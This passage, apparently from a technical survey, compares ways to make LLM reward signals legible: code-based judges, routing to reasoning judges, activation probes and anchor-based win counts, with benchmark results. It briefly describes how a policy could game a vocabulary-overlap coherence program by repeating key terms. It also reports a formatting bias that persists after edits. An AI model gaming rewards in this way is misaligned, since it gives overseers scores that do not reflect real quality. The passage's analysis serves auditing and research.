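*Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) describes the successor, which lets a program abstain when the scores are close and is no longer affected by the order of the responses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs from ten rubrics. The researchers used 500 labelled examples from each dataset to set the thresholds for abstaining and to pick the best programs, usually fewer than 20. Across five datasets, these committees of programs averaged 78.1% accuracy, about the same as a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, and ran 47 times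 as fast. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 85.7%.

The researchers also trained 3-billion-parameter students on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets:

| Labels | Cost of labels | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, by GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus, by programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, by GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
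| JudgeLM, by programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The programs' labels cost 45 to 50 times less than GPT-4's and produced students that scored higher on RewardBench. None of these students is good, though, since guessing would score about 50%. The students trained on GPT-4's labels may also be an unusually weak comparison. In the 2025 experiments, a smaller model trained on GPT-4's labels for about three times as many Prometheus pairs scored 91.9% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, compared with 68.4% for the 2026 student.

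Training a student on the programs' labels also loses most of the programs' legibility. The code faithfully explains each label because it computed the label, but the student is again a network that returns one number, and it may have learned to match the labels using something other than what the code checks. The programs still have an advantage over a judge's archive, because running them on every new rollout takes very little compute and the developer can then easily find where they disagree with the student.

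If the programs supply the rewards directly, every reward comes with its complete calculation. An auditor can find the line that added points for a list, delete it and rescore all past rollouts. But the code may not measure the quality it is named for. In one published example, a program for logical coherence compares the vocabulary of different parts of a response. A muddled answer that keeps repeating its key terms could score well, and a policy might soon learn to write such answers. Both papers test the programs on fixed responses and as a source of labels, so it is unknown how well they would work as rewards.

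An edit that is easy to read can still have surprising effects. A coding agent removed the programs' bonuses for numbered lists, bullet points and headings. After this edit, adding rich formatting to one of two equally good responses changed 13.7% of verdicts, down from 23.1%. But the formatted response won more often, 53.3% of the time instead of 48.9%.

### Sending only some cases to the judge

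A developer can also keep both models and send the judge only part of the work. Suppose a student scores every rollout with one output token, and 10% of rollouts also go to a judge that writes 750 tokens, about as many as the reasoning models in *Z-Reward*. The average per rollout is

$$1 + 0.1 \times 750 = 76 \text{ tokens}$$

This uses about a tenth as many tokens as sending every rollout to the judge, but 76 times as many as using the student alone. In a step with 2,048 rollouts, the judge would evaluate about 205 and generate almost 99% of the tokens.

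Counting output tokens leaves out the cost of reading the responses, and the cases that need a judge may also take it longer. Xu and colleagues measured both effects. Their student compares two responses and estimates how unfamiliar the comparison is, given its training data. Unfamiliar comparisons go to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The student keeps comparisons that are merely close, since a judge may not be able to settle those either. The results on RewardBench were:

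| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 seconds |
| 9.2%, chosen at random | 87.5% | 208 seconds |
| 9.2%, the most unfamiliar | 89.2% | 245 seconds |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 seconds |

Sending 9.2% of pairs to the judge took 22% as long as sending all of them. Nearly half of that time was spent running the student. The judge took about 37% longer on unfamiliar pairs than on random ones.

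The method also helped slightly in reinforcement learning. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% with the student alone, 28.9% when 9.0% of comparisons were sent to the judge, and 29.8% when 18.3% were.

The judge's reasons cover even less of the reward than these percentages imply. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage depended on comparisons with the other three. If each comparison independently has a 10% chance of going to the judge, 27% of responses have at least one judged comparison, but only 0.1% have all three judged. Most responses with a written reason therefore have one for only part of their reward.

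Unfamiliarity also predicts the student's errors imperfectly. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style, the student was right 44.9% of the time and the judge 78.9%. Sending the most unfamiliar 10.7% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the hard comparisons only to 49.2%. Most of the student's errors there were evidently on pairs that seemed familiar, which would not go to the judge and so would have no rationale in the log.

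In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) route cases between two modes of the same judge, one that reasons and one that answers outright. Reasoning used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens, depending on the dataset. It helped most with mathematics and code, and did little for safety and knowledge questions, where it sometimes reduced accuracy. Their router, RACER, learns which cases benefit from reasoning while keeping average compute under a limit. On data like its training data, RACER was as accurate as reasoning on every case, with about half the compute.

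During reinforcement learning, responses soon stop resembling the router's training data, and the router can then use too much compute or choose badly. RACER prepares for this by giving extra training weight to the examples with the lowest accuracy and the highest compute use. On three benchmarks from other sources, with a limit of four times the compute of answering outright, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 90.0% with RACER and 88.9% with the best competing router.

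Routers of this type choose cases by how much reasoning improves accuracy, and these may not be the cases an auditor most wants explained. A developer using RACER would probably have many rationales about code, which programs can often check, and few about safety. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses the judge's uncertainty to decide when to reason. Its 32-billion-parameter version averages 79.2% on RM-Bench, but its easy verdicts also come without reasons.

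### Reading the judge's internal states

A judge can also give a preference without writing anything. *Opening LLM Judges* runs the judge on each pair of answers in both orders, records its internal activations just before it gives a verdict, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human preferences from those activations. The paper tests 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while the probe matched them 84.6% of the time.

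That comparison favors the probe more than it appears to, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%, well above the 50.7% it got with shuffled labels. The probe's advantage disappeared when judges rated one answer at a time against a rubric.

Probes can also supply training labels. A small policy trained on LLMBar pairs labelled with the judge's verdicts ranked 46.3% of held-out pairs correctly. With the probe's labels it ranked 78.7% correctly, and with human labels 82.5%. On a less deceptive benchmark, the probe's labels improved the result by only 1 to 3 points.

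A probe gives an auditor another number without a reason. It also doesn't explain the judge's verdict, because a model's activations can contain information that didn't determine the outcome. The same researchers also changed the activations to see how the verdict changed, which is more useful for finding causes. Switching off a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) cut position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. An auditor can use such a test to locate a bias that doesn't appear in the judge's rationales.

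### Turning the judge's comparisons into rewards

A developer who keeps the judge for every rollout needs a way to turn its verdicts into numbers. The probability of the winning letter is a poor choice, because after written reasoning it is usually close to 0 or 1, as Anthropic found when labelling data for Constitutional AI. *RRC* counts wins instead. In one version, the judge compares each rollout y_i with n fixed reference responses, called anchors:

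$$r(x, y_i) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ a_k]$$

Here a_k is an anchor, the bracket equals 1 when the judge prefers the rollout to the anchor, and α is a scaling factor. A rollout that beats five of eight anchors gets a reward of 5α, and an auditor can read the judge's reasons for all eight comparisons.

With 16 rollouts and eight anchors, each prompt takes 128 comparisons, slightly more than the 120 needed to compare every pair of rollouts. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons when groups are larger. With 64 rollouts, eight anchors take 512, while comparing every pair would take 2,016.

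The researchers trained policies with 8-billion-parameter reward models and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rate was 33.2% with a scalar reward model, 35.8% with the judge's probabilities and 39.4% with wins against anchors. Taking a majority of eight votes for each comparison raised the last figure to 41.3% but took eight times as many judge calls. The judge had also learned from human-written reasons that the scalar model never received, so the reward format accounts for only part of the judge's advantage.

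Another version of the method compares the rollouts with each other, which can produce cycles such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. *RRC* breaks a cycle by overruling the comparison with the weakest support among repeated votes. The reward then contradicts some of the judge's rationales, so the log should record each overruled comparison.

### Exact reasons and subtle qualities

A developer can record the provenance of a reward in any of these designs. They differ more in the other four kinds of legibility:

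| Design | Standard | Reason for one reward | Way to contest it | Changing the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique-writing student | Learned from examples | A critique, if faithful | Check the critique, or replace it and rescore | Relabel and retrain |
| Judge with compressed reasoning | A rubric in the prompt | A reconstruction of uncertain accuracy | Edit a criterion and rerun | Edit the rubric |
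| Named scores | Names and a rating guide | Which score was low | Test that score with edits | Reweight, or rate again and retrain |
| Programs as the reward | The code | The full calculation | Check each step | Edit the code |
| Student trained on programs' labels | Code that the student never received | None | Compare with the programs | Edit the code, relabel and retrain |
| Student with routing to a judge | The judge's instructions, for routed cases | A rationale for some comparisons | Send more cases to the judge | Edit the instructions and retrain the student |
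| Probe | Learned from human labels | None | Compare with human judgments | Relabel and refit |
| Judge's wins as the reward | The judge's instructions | A rationale for each comparison, if faithful | Rerun the comparison | Edit the instructions |

Only the programs give reasons that are certain to be the real ones, which is possible because they measure simple things such as word counts and overlap. On the five datasets in *Codifying the Judge*, the programs were 7.6 points less accurate than GPT-5. A judge or a critique-writing student can discuss whether an apology sounds sincere, which is hard to capture in a short program, but the text costs money to generate and has to be tested for faithfulness. Named scores add little cost but explain little. A developer who must justify individual rewards might accept the programs' lower accuracy, while one training a policy's tone might prefer critiques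 and spend the money on testing them.
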